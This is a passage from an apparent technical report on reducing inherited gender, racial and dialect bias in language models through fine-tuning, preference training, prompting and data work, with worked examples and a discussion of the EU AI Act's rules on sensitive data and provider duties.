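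*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) warns that crude swaps can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. It proposes having a large language model add context to the swapped sentences, so that they are more varied and closer to pre-training text. The developer then discards the sentences that the smaller model being corrected is too uncertain about. This reduced bias on gender benchmarks without making the smaller models worse at predicting text.

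However, the filter may discard text the model needs. A model trained on few sentences about male nurses may be uncertain about a good sentence that mentions one, and the filter would then remove it. A developer could check for this by comparing how many sentences the filter removes for each group and occupation.

### Rewriting whole passages

Demographic rewriting tries to avoid the errors of word lists by changing everything in a passage that depends on a person's demographic group. For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite about 98,000 snippets of text, changing the gender, ethnicity or age of a person in each. They then trained a rewriting model on these examples. Given a passage, the word for the person to change and the new group, the model adjusts the related words throughout.

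They then applied the rewriting model to training data on a large scale. Language models pre-trained on the rewritten text were typically fairer than those trained on the original, and so were models fine-tuned on rewritten versions of standard language tasks. Neither group did worse on those tasks. The work is now mostly of historical interest because it used models based on BERT, which fill in missing words and classify text instead of holding conversations. The dataset of human rewrites may be its most useful product, since it contains examples of careful swaps.

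### Writing a few examples by hand

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021), from OpenAI, is the best-known early demonstration that a tiny dataset could change a large model. Solaiman and Dennison first described how they wanted GPT-3 to respond on sensitive topics, including injustice and inequality. They then wrote 80 questions with sample answers that fit that description, about 120 kilobytes in total, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on them. After testing the models, they added examples where the answers were still weak.

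Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned other copies of the models on neutral, well-written text as a control, because any extra training on good prose might make a model more polite. The models trained on the 80 examples did better than the originals and the controls on human ratings and automatic toxicity scores, and the improvement was greater in larger models. The researchers based the desired answers on human rights law and Western movements for equality, and people elsewhere might have written different ones.

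In *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT-type models on as few as ten sentences in which they had replaced gendered words with more neutral wording. The models' tendency to favour one gender on standard tests fell significantly, with little loss of language ability. Ten sentences can't cover many occupations, so the result depends on the correction spreading to other occupations through shared parameters. The tests also measured how the models choose between words in short sentences, which is much easier to change than a hiring recommendation based on a long application.

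In more recent experiments, described earlier, Luo and colleagues also found that writing better answers was more effective than removing bad examples, though they were studying unanswerable questions, not bias.

### Training on pairs of answers

Developers can also use preference training, which most chatbots already go through, against bias. For a prompt about a nurse's morning, the rejected answer might assume that the nurse is a woman, while the preferred one leaves the gender open. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for one pair *BiasGuard* (2025) gives in this form:

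loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(*w*) / π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*) / π₀(*l*))])

Here *w* is the preferred answer and *l* the rejected one. The model being trained assigns them probabilities π(*w*) and π(*l*), and π₀ denotes the probabilities from a fixed copy made before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to departures from the fixed copy.

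When training starts, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The bracket becomes ln 2 − ln 0.5, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.41. Unlike the curated examples above, each pair includes an answer to avoid as well as one to imitate.

*Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple way to make preference pairs for training a model to rewrite biased sentences. Each pair has the model's own attempt as the rejected answer and a human-edited version as the preferred one. GPT-4 supplied further counterfactual answers. However, this trains a model to edit other people's text, and a model that edits job advertisements well may still rank applicants unfairly.

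DPO can fit its preference pairs too closely by pushing the probabilities of the two responses ever further apart. *BiasGRPO* (2026) says that a variant, identity preference optimisation, limits this gap, and cites a 2024 study that found it the most effective form of DPO for reducing bias. *C2PO* (2025) points out that many fairness methods need expensive social-group labels or hand-picked examples, and proposes finding counterfactual pairs automatically instead.

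Preference training also depends on whose preferences the pairs record. Suppose ten people judge a joke about an ethnic group, and only the three who belong to that group object. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found that when people disagree, DPO skews a model towards the majority view and struggles to learn the minority's. The experiments used GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, which are old models, but a developer today would still have to choose between following the majority and giving more weight to the people the joke is about.

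### Rewarding equal treatment

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward model scores them. An older method, PPO, also trains a "critic" to predict the reward. *BiasGRPO* argues that the critic's predictions can be unreliable on subtle matters such as bias, which makes training unstable. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely.

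Rewarding a model for helpful answers doesn't ensure that it helps everyone equally. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning for following instructions perpetuates bias on public benchmarks. The finding matters to deployers because current chatbots receive this kind of training. It also fits the evidence from OLMo 3 that post-training can unintentionally shift the gender of characters.

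The researchers built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic details. With help from experts, they developed a policy for labelling whether those details should change the answer. For example, James and Emily should get equally good advice on preparing for an interview, but a question about a medicine's safety may need a different answer if the patient is pregnant. For pairs where the details should not matter, the method adjusts the rewards so that the expected reward is equal for both versions. The models then treated the two versions more alike, with no loss of answer quality.

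The older swapping methods do not address which differences are legitimate. A model trained to ignore group terms everywhere could give worse medical advice. A toolmaker that copied a dataset built to reduce bias would also adopt its creators' judgement about when treating people equally means treating them identically.

### Adding missing text

Swapping and preference pairs both build on what the model has already learned. If it has hardly learned a dialect or language, the developer needs to train it on more text in that dialect or language. In *Adapting Pre-trained Language Models to African Languages via Multilingual Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2022), Alabi, Adelani and colleagues continued training existing multilingual models on text in 17 African languages, including Nigerian Pidgin, and in English, French and Arabic. On tasks such as recognising names and classifying news topics, one adapted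 model did about as well as separate models for each language.

With such a model, the Lagos midwife's Pidgin lines would be less likely to cause errors in a system that sorts blog posts by subject. But a model that processes a dialect well may still associate it with less prestigious jobs, as the tests with African American English showed. New text also contains stereotypes of its own. If most of the available writing in a language is news and religious text, the model will learn how journalists and preachers describe people.

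Generating the missing text with another model is cheaper, and OpenAI did this for some languages when it trained GPT-6 Astra, but synthetic data can carry the bias of the model that generated it. A generator asked to write applications from male and female nurses might describe the men as "decisive" and the women as "caring", and the fine-tuned model would then learn the difference. A generator asked to imitate a dialect might make every speaker sound uneducated. Having the generator change only selected details in text written by people gives it fewer opportunities to introduce bias.

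### From a measured gap to a tested model

Suppose an audit finds that a recruitment tool shortlists 46% of nursing applications in standard English but only 40% of the same applications rewritten with Nigerian English phrasing. The tool's developer could proceed as follows.

1. **Locate the gap.** The toolmaker checks which part of the system causes the difference and whether a simpler change would remove it, such as scoring qualifications separately from the personal statement. If not, it records the results as a baseline.
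2. **Divide the applications.** It takes 1,000 past applications, removes identifying details, and sets aside 500 for training, 100 for choosing settings and 400 for the final test. It does this before making the rewritten versions, so that two versions of one application never end up on different sides of the split.
3. **Make the data.** Nurses who use Nigerian English rewrite the applications without changing the facts, and a second person checks them. Both versions of each training application get the same correct assessment. With 500 applications in two versions, the training set has 1,000 examples.
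4. **Record where it came from.** The toolmaker writes the record while the people who did the work can still answer questions about it.
5. **Train with a control.** It fine-tunes one copy of the model on both versions, and another on the same number of examples in standard English only. Repeating each run with different seeds shows how much of the difference is due to chance.
6. **Test on the held-out cases.** It runs the complete tool on the final 400 pairs, checks that the tool still rejects applicants without a nursing licence, and repeats the tests for other groups.

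The 400 pairs are enough to detect the original 6-point gap. If the tool decides differently on 15% of pairs, detecting that gap takes about 330 pairs by the earlier formula for paired tests. Detecting a remaining gap of 3 points would take about 1,300, so the toolmaker could not conclude from this test alone that it had eliminated the bias. The final test should also include phrasing from writers who did not contribute to the training set. Otherwise the model could pass because it had learned the habits of a few people instead of a variety of English.

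Documenting such a dataset is far easier than documenting a web crawl, because a toolmaker that hires 12 nurses can simply ask them the questions in Bender and Friedman's data statement. A record for the example might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Reduce a 6-point gap in shortlisting between two varieties of English |
| Starting model | Exact version, provider, and a link to its public summary |
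| Source and terms | 500 past applications, with the legal basis for reusing them |
| Writers | 12 nurses who use Nigerian English, described as a group, with their pay and instructions |
| Synthetic text | None, or the generating model's version and the prompts |
| Changes and checks | What the writers could change, who checked the facts, how many rewrites failed and why |
| Training | Adapter settings, number of passes, seeds, and the share of ordinary examples |
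| Files | A checksum for each set, including the held-out one |
| Results | Scores before and after, for the corrected model and the control |

The record should also include the rejected rewrites. If most of them came from one writer or one kind of application, the finished dataset underrepresents that writer or kind of application.

### When EU law allows sensitive data

The rewritten applications contain no information about any real applicant's ethnicity. A toolmaker may still want this information, for example to check whether the correction works for real applicants who have reported their ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnicity as a "special category" of personal data, along with health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, and generally prohibits using such data unless a specific exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so only the ordinary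 data protection rules apply to comparing applicants by sex or age.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally contained an exception for correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk AI systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The regulation applies from 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

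The newly included organisations may use the data only if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and only if using the data is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct that bias. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the use be necessary. In a joint opinion in January, the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the stricter test (National Law Review), and the legislators restored it (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

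Article 4a sets six further conditions, all of which apply:

| Condition | Consequence for the toolmaker or hospital |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | It should first consider swapped names and rewritten applications |
| Technical limits on reuse, with strong security and pseudonymisation | It can't add the data to a general training collection |
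| Strict, documented controls on access | Only authorised, confidential staff can work with the data |
| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | Uploading the data to a model provider's fine-tuning service may be unlawful |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | It can't keep the data indefinitely for future audits |
| A written explanation of why the data was strictly necessary | It needs to record which alternatives it considered and why they failed |

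The ban on access by other parties could be the hardest condition to meet for a small firm that has no computers of its own for training. It would need legal advice on whether a contractor that acts only on its instructions counts as another party. Deleting the data also makes an audit harder to repeat. The toolmaker can keep the results, the code and the synthetic pairs, but may have to collect new data on ethnicity to repeat a test on real applicants.

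EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, criticises the amendments for weakening or complicating the safeguards on sensitive data. The conditions are the same as in the old exception, so the criticism applies mainly to the exception's wider reach, which lets many more organisations hold such data. Article 4a also does not require the newly included organisations to look for bias, so a hospital, for example, has no obligation under it to check its shortlisting rates by ethnicity.

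### When fine-tuning makes a deployer a provider

A firm that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified model and have to publish its own public summary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit this to changes that significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

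Fine-tuning against bias uses far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The Commission estimates training computation as 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens required about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. If each of the toolmaker's 1,000 examples has 500 tokens and the model goes through them three times, fine-tuning takes about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or one ten-millionth of the original computation. To reach a third, the toolmaker would have to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens.

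A firm that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. If the firm fine-tunes through the original provider's service, it may be unclear which of the two modified the model. The Commission regards control over the parameters as an important factor in deciding this.

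The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning creates no provider duties, but adds that the guidelines are not legally binding. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission will decide case by case whether a change is significant. The amount of computation used is a poor measure of how much a model's bias has changed, since fine-tuning on 80 examples was enough to alter GPT-3's answers on sensitive topics.

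A firm that becomes a provider has to document only its modification, so its public summary covers only the data it added. A firm below the threshold doesn't have to publish a summary. The European Commission also excludes customers' fine-tuning data from the part of the template where the original provider reports user data. The supplementary data behind a recruitment tool may therefore appear in no public summary, and a hospital that wants to see the record has to ask for it in the contract.

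Fine-tuning can also make a firm the provider of a high-risk *system* if it counts as a "substantial modification", regardless of how much computation is used. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, which covers a change that the original provider's assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a hospital fine-tuned a purchased recruitment tool to change how it ranks applicants, the change could meet this definition. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk recruitment systems to 2 December 2027.

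The hospital would then take on the provider's duties but also gain rights to information. Under the amended Article 25, the original toolmaker would have to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the supplier of the underlying model covering the information and technical access the provider needs.

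## How much inherited bias does fine-tuning remove?

A toolmaker's 1,000 corrected applications are a tiny amount of text compared with a pre-training corpus, and researchers disagree about how much inherited bias such data can remove. According to the bias transfer hypothesis, a model learns its social biases in pre-training and carries them into any later task. Other researchers think the data for the final task matters more, in which case a recruitment tool's bias would come mainly from the past hiring decisions it learned from.

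### Intervening before and after fine-tuning

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested the hypothesis by changing each stage separately. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older BERT-type model, for two tasks: predicting people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

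Before fine-tuning, the researchers removed gender associations from the model's word representations, added random noise to them, or skipped pre-training. None of these changes made much difference to bias in the occupation task. However strong the correction was, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". A model with no pre-training developed almost the same pattern of bias across the 28 occupations as the pre-trained model (a correlation of 0.93), and it can only have learned that pattern from the biographies.

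Steed and colleagues also estimated the size of each influence. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's success rate for women relative to men was 6.5% higher. That relative rate changed by only 0.5% when the pre-trained model's bias was reduced by as much as the correction had achieved for nurses.

Their other results count against the view that correcting the fine-tuning data is enough to remove bias. Balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation barely changed the classifier's bias. For the toxicity task, they deleted every comment that mentioned identity terms such as "gay". A model without pre-training then lost its old pattern of bias. The pre-trained model's bias still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original, and it classified the single word "gay" as toxic. That remaining bias apparently came from pre-training.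 A toolmaker therefore can't rely on balancing counts or deleting words to make a pre-trained model fair.

### Can a correction carry over to a new task?

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that a reduction in bias can carry over when a model is fine-tuned again. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while training it to rely less on words such as "Muslim" when detecting hate speech, then fine-tuned it on a second dataset without any correction. They tried a similar approach for gender, first on occupations and then on working out whom a pronoun refers to.

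In this table, lower scores are better. The hate speech scores measure how much the false positive rates for group terms differ from the overall rate. The gender score is the difference between performance on stereotyped sentences and performance on counter-stereotyped ones.

| Training data | Second dataset only | First dataset, uncorrected, then second | First dataset, corrected, then second | Second dataset only, corrected |
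|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one hate speech dataset, from Gab | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Hate speech from Stormfront, then Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Hate speech from Gab, then Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Occupations, then pronouns | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | Not reported |

The correction's effect clearly persisted when both training stages used the same kind of data. When the stages used different hate speech datasets, most of the improvement came from the extra round of training, whether or not it included a correction. The correction itself added so little that the difference could be chance variation between runs. On the pronoun task, the earlier training made the bias worse, and the correction only partly offset this.

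Dialect was an exception. A model corrected on one set of tweets and then trained on another had 81.2% accuracy on harmless tweets in African American English, compared with 78.8% without the correction. Correcting the model during the final training instead lowered its accuracy slightly.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Steed and colleagues changed the model's general word representations, but the model then relearned the disparity from the biographies. Jin and colleagues trained their model on a task close to the final one and corrected the same kind of error they later measured. They also found that this correction weakened the pressure on the model to rely on group terms again in the second stage. Steed and colleagues consider these results compatible with their own because both suggest that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned earlier.

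### Prompted and instruction-tuned models

Most current tools use a model that the provider has already trained to follow instructions, and many rely on a prompt alone. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3, Mistral and Falcon models on 3,160 sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two occupations. For each of 40 occupations, they measured the gap between how often the model chose that occupation for "he" and for "she", then averaged the sizes of the gaps.

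Instruction tuning reduced the average gap from 40.9% to 34.1% for Mistral 7B and from 30.9% to 29.5% for Falcon 40B, but it hardly changed the pattern across occupations (correlations of 0.99 and 0.98). Prompted answers also followed the pattern of the model's underlying probabilities, with correlations of at least 0.94.

A high correlation means that the same occupations leaned the same way, but it would stay just as high if every gap halved. Llama 3 70B's average gap fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the researchers put the question as a prompt instead of comparing probabilities, even though the pattern persisted. The researchers make no claim about causes, but the small reductions from instruction tuning suggest that general post-training leaves much of this bias in place.

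The amount of task data probably explains much of the difference from Steed's results. A classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of biographies can learn a lot from them, including new bias, while a model that receives only an instruction has to rely on what it already learned. The choice of pre-trained model therefore probably matters more for a recruitment tool built on a prompt than for one fine-tuned on many past decisions.

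### Is the bias gone or only hidden?

The worry that corrections hide bias began with word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in older language systems. Researchers measured a word's gender bias by comparing its vector with the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", and designed corrections to reduce the measured bias.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, and only the first records this difference. "Nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" is (−0.5, 0.7) and "engineer" is (0.6, −0.8). Setting the first number to zero removes the measured bias from all three words. The second number is still similar for "nurse" and "receptionist" and very different for "engineer", so a program could use it to sort the words by their old gender associations.

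In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that real word vectors still carry gender bias after correction. They used a program to divide the 1,000 most gender-biased words into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the words' original gender bias with almost 100% accuracy before correction, and with 92.5% and 85.6% accuracy after correction by two different methods. For the same two methods, a classifier trained on 1,000 corrected words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% and 96.5% accuracy.

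Recoverable information isn't always harmful, since a model needs to have learned that most nurses are women to answer some questions about the nursing workforce. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a résumé-sorting program could learn from the remaining associations to favour men.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether a lower internal bias score goes with fairer results. They raised and lowered the bias in word vectors, trained hundreds of models on them, and measured the models' errors in interpreting pronouns and detecting hate speech. They found no relationship that held across tasks and languages. In some conditions, a lower internal score went with a larger gap in errors between groups.

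Part of the mismatch came from the choice of words and test data. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using the same words for both kinds of measure and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a strong correlation that disappeared when the researchers calculated the internal score on a different dataset. A toolmaker should therefore judge a correction by the gap in shortlisting rather than by the internal score.

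Post-training can also produce a model that passes direct tests for bias but fails indirect ones. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. On direct questions, such as whether the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver", biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. When the model had to pair "black" and "white" with other words, it linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons 64.1% of the time before post-training and 91.4% afterwards, compared with the 50% expected from random pairing.

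The increase is less alarming than it sounds, because the rate was only 38.5% when the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white". Experiments on the smaller 8B model suggest that post-training had made it more likely to interpret those two words as colours in ambiguous prompts, which would not trigger what it had learned about avoiding racial bias. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, but others might not count a pairing of colours. For a hospital, the more useful lesson is that a correction may work only when the text refers to race in an obvious way.

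### Side effects

Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned the 8B model on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.3% when they trained only the early layers. On a set of questions that included some from BBQ, the original model failed to give a clear answer 0.7% of the time. This rose to 3.7% when they trained the early layers, and to about 17% when they trained the late layers or all of them. Some of the unclear replies were positive statements about race that did not answer the question. Training all layers reduced biased answers to direct questions from 61.1% to 0.5%, but part of that drop may have come from the model not answering.

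Reducing bias can also make a model less capable in general. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that BiasEdit, a method that edits selected parameters, reduced several kinds of bias but made every edited model significantly worse at modelling language. The paper also reports that counterfactual data augmentation worked well on some kinds of bias and poorly on others.

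Correcting a model's bias for certain words may not even correct it for their synonyms. *BiasEdit* tests this with a score where 50 is neutral. After editing, Llama 3 8B's score for race improved from 58.8 to 53.5, but Mistral 7B's score for gender moved further from neutral, from 48.2 to 58.2.

Correcting one bias can make others worse. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used preference training on 3,847 BBQ questions about gender to correct gender bias in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then tested the models on nine attributes. Overall results improved for most attributes. But when the story left the answer open, the models more often named a person without evidence on questions about some attributes. Accuracy on these questions fell significantly in all three models for physical appearance, and it also fell for sexual orientation and disability.

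*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found the largest side effects, both good and bad, in scores for religion. Because of such side effects, a toolmaker that corrects a gap for Nigerian English has to repeat its tests for other groups.

Corrections designed for one language can also fail in another. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that a literal Spanish translation of an English gender test was misleading because almost all its nouns for both science and art are grammatically feminine. Even after rebuilding the word lists, they found no consistent link between the internal scores and the models' errors in Spanish.

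Training can also push a model too far the other way. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that answer surveys in place of people. Instruction tuning made the simulated answers more benevolent in four of the five sizes of Qwen2.5 tested. A researcher using such a model to estimate public attitudes would find too few hostile or selfish answers. The later models that favoured Black names in Gao and colleagues' hiring study may also have been over-corrected.

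### Does a correction last?

Deployers often fine-tune a model for reasons unrelated to bias. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained 235 versions on ordinary conversations and another 96 on coding tasks, then tested them on BBQ.

Fine-tuning on harmless data changed the models' fairness, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Coding data mostly lowered it. Llama's fairness was relatively stable, while Mistral's varied most. LoRA and another method that adds small trainable parts inside the model were less disruptive than methods that train an artificial prompt. Scores for sexual orientation and nationality were especially sensitive, and changes often did not show in the average.

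These experiments started from models with the provider's general post-training but no separate correction for bias, so they are indirect evidence about whether a toolmaker's own correction would survive. Jin's results are more direct and suggest that it may survive only in part. *RobustDebias* (2026) describes a method designed to last, whose effect remained steady through later fine-tuning on much larger datasets. However, the experiments used BERT-type models, so they don't show whether the method would work for a current chatbot.

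### Comparison with other remedies

Changing the prompt is the cheapest alternative. Sivakumar and colleagues tried several approaches on the same pronoun test, with these results for Llama 3 8B:

| Change to the prompt | Average gap | Accuracy when the answer was clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 94.9% |
| An instruction against bias | 25.8% | 94.2% |
| Asking the model to explain possible stereotypes first | 29.0% | 94.0% |
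| A first question with neutral placeholders, then the original terms | 5.7% | 90.3% |
| A statement that reverses stereotypes, such as "most flutists are men" | 9.3% | 96.0% |

The plain instruction hardly reduced the gap, and asking for an explanation widened it slightly. The two successful methods did not work reliably across models. For example, the placeholder method left the pattern of bias in Mistral and Falcon almost unchanged. Reversing stereotypes also biased the model in the opposite direction for many occupations, which would be undesirable in a recruitment tool.

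Other evidence is more favourable to self-correction. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapted five methods that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. It tested them on three models, as examples in the prompt, as fine-tuning data, or as guidance for revising an answer, and compared them with eleven existing corrections. Revision alone and revision combined with fine-tuning had the two best average ranks. Average bias fell to as low as 2% with 90% accuracy on reasoning tests, and bias on attributes the methods had not targeted fell by up to 14.8%. Revision may have worked better here than in Sivakumar's tests because the guidance was more specific, but the models and tests also differed. Revision requires no access to the model's parameters, so a deployer using a closed model could try it first.

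Editing activations, the model's internal signals while it processes a prompt, avoids retraining. In a direct comparison by Sun and colleagues, it reduced bias less than fine-tuning did. Replacing the signals for "black" and "white" with signals from a clearly racial context reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%, while fine-tuning the early layers reduced them to 42.3%. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) report in *Steer Like the LLM* that activation editing often does worse than prompting, although their own version narrowed or closed the gap on several tests. They did not test social bias.

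Evidence on filtering the data before pre-training is much thinner, because a fair comparison requires retraining the model. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did this on a small scale with word vectors, removing less than 5% of the text to make stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences more balanced. They compared the results with those of correcting the vectors after training. When they corrected the vectors, a lower internal bias score tended to go with a smaller gap between groups in the share of English hate speech detected, but when they balanced the text, it tended to go with a larger gap. Only the provider can filter a large model's pre-training data, and the 25 data recipes that Yahia and colleagues tested left the overall pattern of stereotypes much the same.

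None of these experiments tested correcting decisions afterwards, for example by having a person review applicants just below the cut-off. Such a review would work with a closed model and could catch some unfair rejections, but it would not change biased comments about applicants. Using different cut-offs for different groups would require data on each applicant's group and might itself be unlawful discrimination.

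### When fine-tuning is the better choice

Toolmakers should usually try a simpler fix first, either a prompt change or guided revision, because they can test it within days and undo it immediately. Fine-tuning is the better choice when these fixes fail on the toolmaker's own test pairs and the tool performs one stable task, such as assessing nursing applications. Fine-tuning also requires control over the model version and enough examples with correct answers. Past shortlisting decisions may not be suitable examples, since a model trained on them can learn the bias they contain.

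Toolmakers should correct inherited bias during the last round of training. In Jin's hate speech experiments, correcting the model during the final task worked much better than correcting it beforehand, and Taraghi's results show that later training can shift fairness even when the data is harmless. A toolmaker teaching its model both to rank nurses and to treat Nigerian English fairly should therefore train on both sets of examples together.

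Fine-tuning is a weaker choice for a general assistant, which people use for far more tasks than a toolmaker can cover with examples or tests. It is also a poor fit for a closed model that the provider replaces every few months, because the toolmaker would have to repeat the training and audit for each new version.
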